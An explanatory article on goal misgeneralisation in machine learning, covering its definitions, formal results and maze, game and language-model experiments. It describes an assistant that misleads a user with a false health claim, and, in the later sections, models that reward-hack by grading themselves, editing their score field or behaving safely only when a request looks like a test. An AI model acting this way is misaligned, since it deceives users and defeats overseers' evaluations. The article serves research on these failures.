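# Goal misgeneralisation in deployed learned systems: telling reduced reward from harmful behaviour

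## What are goal misgeneralisation, a reward shortfall and net harm?

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a machine-learning system does well in training and stays competent when its surroundings change, but then competently does something other than what its designers wanted. AI safety researchers described the problem in 2019 and settled on the present name in 2022. Much of their early evidence comes from video games and simulated mazes, where a wrong goal lowers the score. They worry about the same failure in systems that act in the world, where it can harm people.

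A low score does not show how serious the failure was. The system may have helped less than its designers hoped, or it may have left people worse off than if it had never been switched on. The score also does not show whether the system had the wrong goal or lacked the ability to achieve the right one.

### An assistant that books restaurants

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a developer trains an AI assistant to help Alice with her social life. Alice usually meets her friends in restaurants. When she asks for a meeting with Bob, the assistant offers a table at a restaurant called Thai Noodle, and she is pleased. During the pandemic, Alice would rather see Bob on a video call, but the assistant still offers a table at Thai Noodle.

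The intended goal, which is what the designers want the system to achieve, was to arrange Alice's meetings where she prefers to have them. The assistant instead learned to arrange her meetings in restaurants. This is a proxy goal, a different goal that called for much the same behaviour in training. No training conversation distinguished the two goals, because Alice always preferred a restaurant. Shah and colleagues treat the absence of a pandemic as a "fixed" feature of the training period and point out that there are always many such features, including cheap clean water in rich countries and the absence of a major world war. A change in one of them causes a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in deployment, when people use it.

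Suppose first that the assistant books the table and Alice cancels it. She keeps the same evening, which the assistant had already checked against Bob's diary, and sends Bob a link to a call instead. The assistant helped her less than she hoped, but she is no worse off than she would have been without it. This is underperformance, meaning results below what people expected or could have attained, but not below what would have happened without the system.

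The conversation Shah and colleagues imagine goes worse. Alice turns down the table and asks for a video call. The assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry. When she says she would rather not get sick, it tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID, which is false. Alice believes it and gives in. Without the assistant, she would have called Bob from home. Now she runs a risk she had meant to avoid, and she carries a false belief about vaccines into later decisions. The dinner was a worse choice than the call even if she stays well, because whether she falls ill is partly luck. This is net harm, which means that the results are, on the whole, worse than the no-deployment baseline, the value of what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system.

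The assistant has the same proxy goal in both versions, so knowing that it aims for restaurants is not enough to tell which of the two evenings Alice had.

### Reward, return and the shortfall

The rule by which a system chooses its actions, learned in training, is its policy. For Alice's assistant the actions are messages and bookings, and the policy takes in the conversation so far and yields a probability for each possible next step. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind most of the experiments on this subject, designers attach a number, the reward, to what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more. The total that a policy collects over time is its return. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

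r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each meeting held the way Alice would choose if she were correctly informed, and γ is 0.9. Three such meetings in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If only the first of the three is held that way, the return is 1.

The expected reward is the average reward that designers forecast for deployment before releasing a system, usually from training or test scores. The realised reward is the average the system obtains in deployment, measured against the intended goal. The shortfall is the expected reward minus the realised reward. To use invented figures, if 95 of every 100 test bookings suited Alice, the expected reward is 0.95 per booking. If only 20 in 100 suit her during the pandemic, the realised reward is 0.20 and the shortfall is 0.75.

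The shortfall is 0.75 whether Alice cancelled the other 80 tables or let the assistant persuade her to keep them. The reward counts only meetings that suited her, so a cancelled dinner and one that spreads illness both earn zero. Designers could partly fix this by deducting reward for illness. The shortfall would still measure the distance from a forecast, though, and a forecast can be too high even for a system that does plenty of good. If the assistant had earned a reward of 0.60 and Alice would have earned 0.50 by herself, the shortfall would be 0.35 even though the assistant had left her better off.

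Regret, the best return attainable in a situation minus the return the policy obtains there, has the same limitation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theoretical work on AI risk often measures performance against the optimum, and that performance can fall short of the optimum without being detrimental. They count performance as detrimental when it falls below the value attained with no agent deployed. Net harm in this sense can be small. In their example, a robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but nobody would call the result a catastrophe.

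The definition of goal misgeneralisation involves the same choice of baseline. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a recent formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts optimally by the training objective in all the training situations, but in new situations acts optimally by some other objective and does very badly by the training objective. "Very badly" means far below the best possible policy, so a system could meet this definition and still leave its users better off than no system at all.

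### Wrong goal, lack of ability, wrong reward

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation more loosely, for any learning system. In the new situation, the system still has the abilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition concerns only behaviour, so applying it doesn't require finding a goal inside the network. The best-known case is a video-game agent that learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still mostly ran to the end.

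The first condition excludes capability misgeneralisation, in which a system loses its competence in new situations and pursues no coherent goal. The scheduler would have this problem if restaurants changed their booking forms during the pandemic and the scheduler began to garble them, sending Bob invitations for dates that do not exist.

The distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that plans with one learned model of how the world responds and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model will probably reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the model of reward is systematically wrong, the same improvement can do harm by helping the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. More practice with booking forms would fix the garbled invitations,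 but an assistant with the goal of booking restaurants would still book Alice a table, and would do it faster.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on a flawed reward in a way that the designers did not want. If the developer had rewarded the scheduler for every confirmed reservation, it might fill Alice's week with dinners that she never asked for. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback given was correct, but it was consistent with more than one goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal one that the designers have in mind, the one that they build into training, and the one that best describes what the system ends up doing. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the first and the second, and goal misgeneralisation from a gap between the second and the third.

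This distinction is hard to apply without knowing what the feedback was, and outsiders and even developers may not know. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. If so, this was goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Both faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes: designers specify a goal imperfectly, and the system then generalises badly from that specification.

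### Kind of failure and severity of result

The kind of failure and the severity of its result vary independently, which gives four combinations. Three of the examples in the table are experimental results from Shah and colleagues. The power grid example is a hypothetical case from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach to avoiding severe harm from advanced AI.

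| | Underperformance | Net harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong goal** | A language model, Gopher, saw ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before it answered. | An agent in a simulated world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Paired with a guide that took a wrong order, it followed the guide and lost points steadily. |
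| **Lack of ability** | The researchers turned the same sphere-visiting agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. | An AI agent that runs a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. |

The sphere-visiting agent's behaviour counts as net harm only in terms of the game's score. It harmed nobody, but following the bad guide earned a clearly negative score, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The outage counts as net harm only if whoever would otherwise have run the grid would not have damaged the line, or if the damage outweighs the good the agent had done before.

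Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. The two sphere-visiting results fit this, since the confused agent stood still and the competent one ran up losses. But the argument is about how bad each kind of failure can get, and a particular accident may still do more harm than a particular case of goal misgeneralisation. An accident on a power grid may do a great deal of damage, whereas a needless question about the number 6 takes the user a few seconds to answer.

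An older pair of terms invites this confusion. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" from "malign" failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it cannot handle. In a malign failure, it competently pursues an unintended goal. The terms name the kind of failure (the table's rows, not its columns), although they sound like degrees of severity. Christiano allowed that benign failures might even threaten human survival where the stakes are high enough, as human incompetence might. By the same definition, "What's 6?" is a malign failure. He also granted that the distinction can blur. If a system guesses people's preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for whatever best satisfies that guess, its small error of ability works like a wrong goal.

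### How the name came about

The idea first appeared as part of a narrower one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discussed trained models that search for outputs scoring high on some internal objective. They used "inner alignment" for the problem of making that objective match the one used in training, and they foresaw that a model's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective did not. In their example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. But a system can pursue a wrong goal without any internal search, and by 2021 some researchers were using "objective robustness" for the broader property, judged by behaviour, of keeping to the training objective in new situations. Langosco and colleagues called their results "objective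 robustness failures" in an earlier version of their paper, then adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

"Goal misgeneralisation" has become a standard term. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, lists it in its glossary as a training failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data. A forum post, *Here's two different ways an AI can turn out unfriendly*, calls the term misleading, on the ground that a primate, for instance, is not misgeneralising a concept of genetic fitness.

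## Why can training with a correct reward produce the wrong goal?

Two policies that act the same way in every training situation earn the same rewards there, so even correct rewards cannot distinguish between them. The policies may still pursue different goals, but the difference shows only in a new situation where those goals require different actions.

### Two goals, one set of rewards

Friedl and colleagues give an example in which developers train an agent to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. The agent could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say about it, and both policies score perfectly. If the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, an agent that predicts correctness will label it incorrect, whereas an agent that predicts the engineer's opinion will label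 it correct. More training on code that the engineer can judge would not distinguish the two policies, because they give the same answers on all of it.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, under all the conditions available for training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. They prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal if three assumptions hold: the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a proxy; under some new condition, every policy that is optimal for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal; and the method may produce any agent that is optimal in training.

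The proof uses an agent that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended goal, so the method may produce this agent. Under the new condition, it does very badly at the intended goal.

The lemma depends heavily on its premise about the training method. Real training methods favour some perfect-scoring agents over others, because the design of the network, the form of its inputs and the order of its training make some solutions more likely. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. When the rewards are consistent with several goals, these biases determine which one the agent learns, and it may be the intended one. The lemma shows that correct feedback alone cannot rule out the wrong goal, but it does not show how likely that goal is.

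If the engineer does make mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, the two goals no longer earn equal reward, because copying the engineer, mistakes included, earns more than being right. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that is optimal in training then copies the engineer. But the feedback was wrong, so this is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralisation.

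### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training, but comes apart from it in the new environment.

Without enough diversity in training, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail when anything changes, which is capability misgeneralisation. Whatever goal the agent pursues must also have correlated with reward in training, because the agent scored well there.

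Diversity is on this list even though diverse training is the usual remedy for bad generalisation, because its effect depends on which features vary. In the coin game, the levels differed in their layout and obstacles, so the agent became good at running and jumping. But the coin was at the far end of every level, so the variety didn't help distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of getting to the end.

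Both conditions are easy to meet, as Langosco and colleagues point out, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But an agent could meet both and still learn the intended goal. Whether it does depends mostly on inductive bias, and there are reasons to expect that bias to favour a proxy. A proxy may rely on simpler features, or on features that the network learns more readily. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. For example, an agent that has to find keys before it can open chests gets more frequent practice at collecting keys than at opening chests, which is what the designers reward.

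Humans are the standard example. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Food is a more immediate and frequent goal than descendants. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy. A proxy can therefore help a learner as long as the conditions that made it useful last.

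### When telling situations are rare

The ambiguity lemma covers training in which the two goals never diverge. Large-scale training will often include a few situations in which they do, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that these may not be enough to correct the agent.

One model of goal misgeneralisation represents the world as a collection of levels, each a fully specified situation, such as a maze with its walls, a mouse and a piece of cheese in given places. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. This happens when the cheese is in the corner, because the same shortest path leads to both. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy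 that is optimal for the proxy earns a return more than C below the best possible under the intended goal. For example, when the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can satisfy the proxy by running to the corner and staying there, without ever reaching the cheese.

Returns in each level lie between 0 and 1. Four numbers then describe the problem, shown here with invented values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
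|---|---|---|
| α | Share of distinguishing levels in training | 0.01 |
| β | Share of distinguishing levels in deployment | 0.9 |
| C | Amount by which a proxy-following policy can fall short in a distinguishing level | 0.8 |
| ε | Tolerance: how far below the best average return training may stop | 0.02 |

The tolerance ε is there because no real training run finds a perfect policy. Training ends with one that is good enough, and ε sets how close to perfect that must be.

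Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, some policy pursues only the proxy and still counts as near-optimal in training. One such policy acts optimally for the proxy in every level, and in each distinguishing level it falls more than C short on the intended goal. It loses nothing in the 99% of training levels that are non-distinguishing, and at most the whole return of 1 in each of the remaining 1%. Its average loss in training is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02, so training could stop there.

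In deployment, the same policy still loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, but these are now only 10% of levels. It loses more than 0.8 in each of the others, so its average loss exceeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a perfect policy would earn 1 in every level, the proxy-following policy scores at least 0.99 in training and less than 0.28 in deployment. A designer who used the training score to predict the deployment score would overestimate it by more than 0.71.

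Such a policy exists, but the theorem leaves open whether training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise a possibility and do not model the learner's biases. The condition suggests reducing the risk by raising α, through including more distinguishing levels, or by lowering ε, through more thorough training. More thorough training cannot help when α is zero, because even a perfect training score is then compatible with the proxy. This was true of the restaurant-booking assistant, because none of its training conversations took place in a pandemic.

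### Training against the worst case

Raising α is easy for someone who knows what the proxy is, but usually nobody does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose using a second algorithm, the adversary, to search for the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. The policy trains on those levels, and the process repeats. The aim, called minimax expected regret, is a policy whose regret is as low as possible on the worst mixture of levels the adversary can choose.

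Their second theorem is that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of levels deployment brings. In this model the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one in deployment. In the example, its loss in deployment is at most 0.02. The proxy-following policy does not meet the theorem's condition, because an adversary could choose only distinguishing levels and push its regret above 0.8.

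Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low score. An adversary that looks only for low scores can choose mazes in which a wall cuts the cheese off from the mouse. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the mouse learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection for most of the training mixtures, and the agents failed even in ordinary levels. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids unsolvable mazes because their regret is zero.

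The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- Developers must be able to train in the distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. For the booking assistant, this means simulating a pandemic before there is one.
- The reward must be correct in those levels too, although unusual cases are where designers are likeliest to specify it badly.
- The policy must be able to tell which level it is in. If an assistant cannot tell whether there is a pandemic, no single way of acting is best in both cases, and the guarantee weakens, perhaps by a lot.
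- The adversary must find the worst mixture. If it misses by some amount, the guarantee loosens in proportion.

A limit on regret does not rule out net harm, because the best attainable return may be below the no-deployment baseline. Suppose the best possible policy would earn 0.50 and people would manage 0.60 without the system. A policy with a regret of 0.02 then earns 0.48 and does net harm. If the system could always stand aside without lowering the return people would achieve alone, the best attainable return would be at least the baseline, and a policy with a regret of 0.02 would fall at most 0.02 below it. But this is an additional assumption, and it helps only if the reward counts every harm that matters. Marklund and colleagues find a similar gap in Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which makes goal-directedness precise but does not specify what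 counts as a low reward.

### Mazes with cheese, keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both theorems in small simulated mazes. These tests could not have shown net harm, because the mouse earned points for cheese or for opened chests and never lost any. Its lowest possible score was zero, the same as with no mouse in the maze.

The experiment used three tasks. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy was the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy was the dish on which the cheese usually lay. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needed one key for each chest, and only chests earned reward. Most training levels held 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The distinguishing levels held 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison,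 then tested the agents on newly generated distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, produced the wrong goal when distinguishing levels were rare. In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that misgeneralised did well in non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in the coin game, but they did not try smaller shares above zero. Because the threshold differed about tenfold between such similar mazes, these results provide little basis for a general rule about how many distinguishing examples are enough.

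Longer training helped a little, as expected if it lowers ε. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

The regret-based methods worked by making rare levels common in training. The simpler one stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. A more flexible one, ACCEL, also made altered copies of them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal with only 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with exact knowledge of the regret, which performed well in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to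 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels to copy, ACCEL succeeded only when its alterations could turn non-distinguishing levels into distinguishing ones. The regret-based methods roughly doubled the training time.

Keys and Chests exposed a weakness in the method. Calculating regret requires knowing the best return attainable in a level, which an algorithm normally has to estimate. The researchers used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. With only three chests in the maze, the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate was probably too low and the regret looked smaller than it was. The adversary then failed to favour the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. ACCEL did well with exact regret, but the researchers had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level to calculate it. Nobody can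 do that for a task such as arranging someone's social life. The method therefore avoids having to guess the proxy, but only if one knows how well an ideal policy would do.

### Which proxy the agent learns

Neither theorem predicts which of the available goals an agent will learn. A further test with the dish shows that a small change in the mouse's input can decide this, even when the rewards stay the same. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. When only one grid marked the dish, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of that grid made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse.

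Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such biases on a larger scale. They trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and another 96 also went through a second stage, with either a different goal or the same one again. Brown and Young then placed each of the 108 agents in 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded across 100 attempts which object it reached first, if any. The agents' training mazes had each held only one object, so the reward did not determine how an agent should choose between two.

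The agents nevertheless chose consistently. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent, much as chess ratings score players, and used three quarters of the pairs to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often about 90% of the time. We would expect this of agents with some kind of goal, rather than agents that act aimlessly in unfamiliar surroundings.

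Salient features dominated these goals, and shape generally counted for more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond went for red things and showed little preference for diamonds. Colour also outweighed shape in one of the mazes built by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The bias depends on the particular combination of network, images and task, so developers cannot look it up.

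Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened it, but the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already earn the reward by seeking red things, so it had little left to learn about crosses.

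Brown and Young built a simple model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten hidden numbers, matching the total number of colours and shapes in the tests. These numbers determine how much the agent values each feature, and an object's value v is the sum of its features' values. When the object is alone in the maze, the modelled probability that the agent reaches it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Simulated training raises the goal object's value until it levels off at a fixed ceiling, and salient features receive more of the increase. A second stage of training starts where the first ended.

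A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the findings about two-stage training. Suppose all features are equally salient and start at zero, and the ceiling is 2.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Its value rises by only 1 more before reaching the ceiling, and red and cross each get half of that increase. Red therefore ends up higher than it would after either stage alone, and cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

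In the full model, features differ in salience and can affect one another, and the 57 fitted parameters are the same for every agent. Brown and Young fitted them to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained under additional conditions, such as with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model identified the preferred object in 88% of the pairs that were not near-ties, or 79% when the researchers disregarded attempts in which the agent reached neither object. It was nearly as accurate for training histories left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse, so an agent's final task is a poor guide to its goal. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, which suggests that the order of the stages matters less than their content.

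If this approach carried over to larger systems, developers could use a training plan to predict, before deployment, which proxies a system was likely to pick up. Brown and Young are working towards this, since language models also go through several stages of training. So far they have tested the model only on one type of network in small mazes, with a single training run for each agent.

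## How badly did the systems do in the experiments?

Almost all the systems scored below the best score attainable in the same situation. Few did worse than a random policy, which picks each action by chance, and only one scored clearly below the score for doing nothing.

### Needless questions, shields and keys

In the mildest failure, the language model Gopher asked a needless question about a number already in the sum, so the user had to send one extra message. Shah and colleagues tested the 280-billion-parameter model on sums with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. After ten worked examples with two unknowns each, Gopher asked the right questions when a sum had one or three. When there were none, it still asked a question, although its instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. It had apparently learned to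 ask at least one question before answering. The user still got an answer, so the dialogue was worse than the best attainable one but better than no dialogue.

In Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14 × 14 grid, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in games of 25 steps, which almost always ended with some monsters still alive, and then let it play for 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it could no longer use.

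This agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained in 200-step games, but it still collected some apples. An agent trained in 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step games. Monster Gridworld has penalties, so a bad policy can score below zero. But once the monsters are gone, shields are useless and fetching them only wastes time.

In Keys and Chests, the agent also mainly lost time. In an earlier version of the game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent's discount factor was 0.999, so a 100-step detour reduces the value of a chest by about 10% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Occasionally the agent lost more, because it spent the rest of the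 game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of keys it already held and left chests unopened.

The agent's return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. This shortfall may differ from the regret, because the best attainable return may not be the same in both kinds of maze. The score could not fall below zero, since the game never deducts points.

### Missed coins and cheese

In CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else affects the score. An agent scores 0 whether it stands still, dies at the first obstacle or runs expertly past the coin, so we can't use the score to tell whether the agent did harm.

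Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels. After they moved the coin, the agent still collected some coins by bumping into them on its way to the end of the level, so the researchers calculated how often it would have hit an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, which suggests that it had not ignored coins completely. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent, it scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not, so the points it still scored were apparently luck.

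Varying the coin's position in as few as 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to find coins anywhere by spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level.

A similar remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained a simulated mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it still went there after they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, which they enlarged step by step. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. As in CoinRun, the agents scored below the best attainable, but no agent could have scored lower than one that did nothing.

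In another maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers left out trials in which the agent could reach the gem only by going through the line. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines. The 89% therefore shows how often the agent preferred colour to shape, but it does not measure how well the agent performed or how much anyone lost.

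### An empty forest and a bad guide

Tree Gridworld shows how a system's own success can cause the distribution shift. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, on a grid with room for 10. Shah and colleagues made the chance that a new tree appears at each step depend on n, the number still standing:

chance = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

With nine trees standing, the chance that a tree grows back on a given step is about 0.29, so the tenth returns after three or four steps on average. The chance falls to about 0.17 with three trees standing and to one in a million with none.

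The agent learns continuously, with no separate deployment phase, so at any moment its past experience serves as training and the present as the test. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always brought more reward, and its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cleared most of its 256 parallel copies of the forest and then received almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained, and the forests recovered. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back.

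The agent could not score worse than doing nothing, which also scores 0 in this game. For a while it probably did worse than the random policy it had started with, which seldom chopped a tree but usually left ten standing. Doing nothing would also have left ten. If anyone had valued the standing trees, the agent would have done net harm that its score did not measure.

Only the sphere-visiting agent, when it followed a bad guide, scored clearly worse than it would have by doing nothing. It moved around a simulated area 32 metres square that contained obstacles and five spheres. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the correct order was sometimes present and sometimes vanished partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

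Shah and colleagues tested the agent with several kinds of partner, 100 times each. One was an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner and scored far below a random policy. Its inputs included its recent reward, so it had the information needed to detect that something was wrong.

In a worked example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant that picks flights does worse than choosing at random. It learns Alice's taste from two past bookings. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night and was not the cheapest. The assistant scores each flight by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it leaves at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 predict both bookings equally well. An assistant with those weights prefers expensive night flights, and from a new list it picks the one Alice would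 like least. This is a hand calculation, and it shows only that such an assistant fits the data.

### Designed failures and accidental ones

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Langosco and colleagues altered existing games so that a proxy would work in training and fail in the test. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

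Unlike the other systems, the sphere-visiting agent came from a separate project on learning by imitation, and nobody had trained it to misgeneralise. But its very low score depended on having a guide that was always wrong, which would be rare in real situations.

Shah and colleagues also count some accidental failures in image recognition as goal misgeneralisation. One program for recognising malignant skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Such cases show that shortcuts arise without anyone planning them, but we can't use a list of known failures to estimate how often systems learn the wrong goal, because it leaves out the systems that learned the intended one. Shah and colleagues suggest changing many features that stayed fixed in training, one after another, and counting how many changes expose a wrong goal.

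### Correct rewards for language models

Newer experiments test for the same failure in language models trained by reinforcement learning. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes work with the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, presented at ICML in 2026. The team trained models in four games with deliberate loopholes, which the models learned to exploit. In one game, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, the kind of misleading correlation that leads to goal misgeneralisation. The models learned to go by the style, and behaved safely when a request looked like a test but unsafely when it looked like ordinary use.

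The other three games are specification gaming because the reward itself was at fault, although IBM Research presents all four as one kind of risk. In the first, models graded their own answers and earned reward for claiming to be right, with few checks. The second rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, whatever their quality. In the third, models could edit the field that contained their score. The account gives no scores for any of the games, so it does not show how much the shortcuts reduced performance.

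*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports specification gaming. In text versions of small grid games, leading models earned high visible rewards while failing a hidden safety objective. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before trying the safe one.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a forum post by Ariana Azarbal, reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can make a model more prone to reward hacking, even when training and test tasks come from the same distribution. In the training data, 32% of the reasoning passages stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model may have learned from the reasoning as well as the outcomes. Without a distribution shift, though, this is not goal misgeneralisation in the usual sense.

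#### Wasted searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the help of web search and a Python interpreter. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual and half mathematical. The researchers added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The model earned reward only for correct final answers.

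They then put the tag on mathematical questions, where searching the web does not help. On a set of school problems, the search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so the harm was mostly wasted effort.

A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, did more damage. The search rate on the school problems rose by only 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it. Before training, the model had scored 89.0% with the same instruction, so training made it worse at these problems when the cue appeared.

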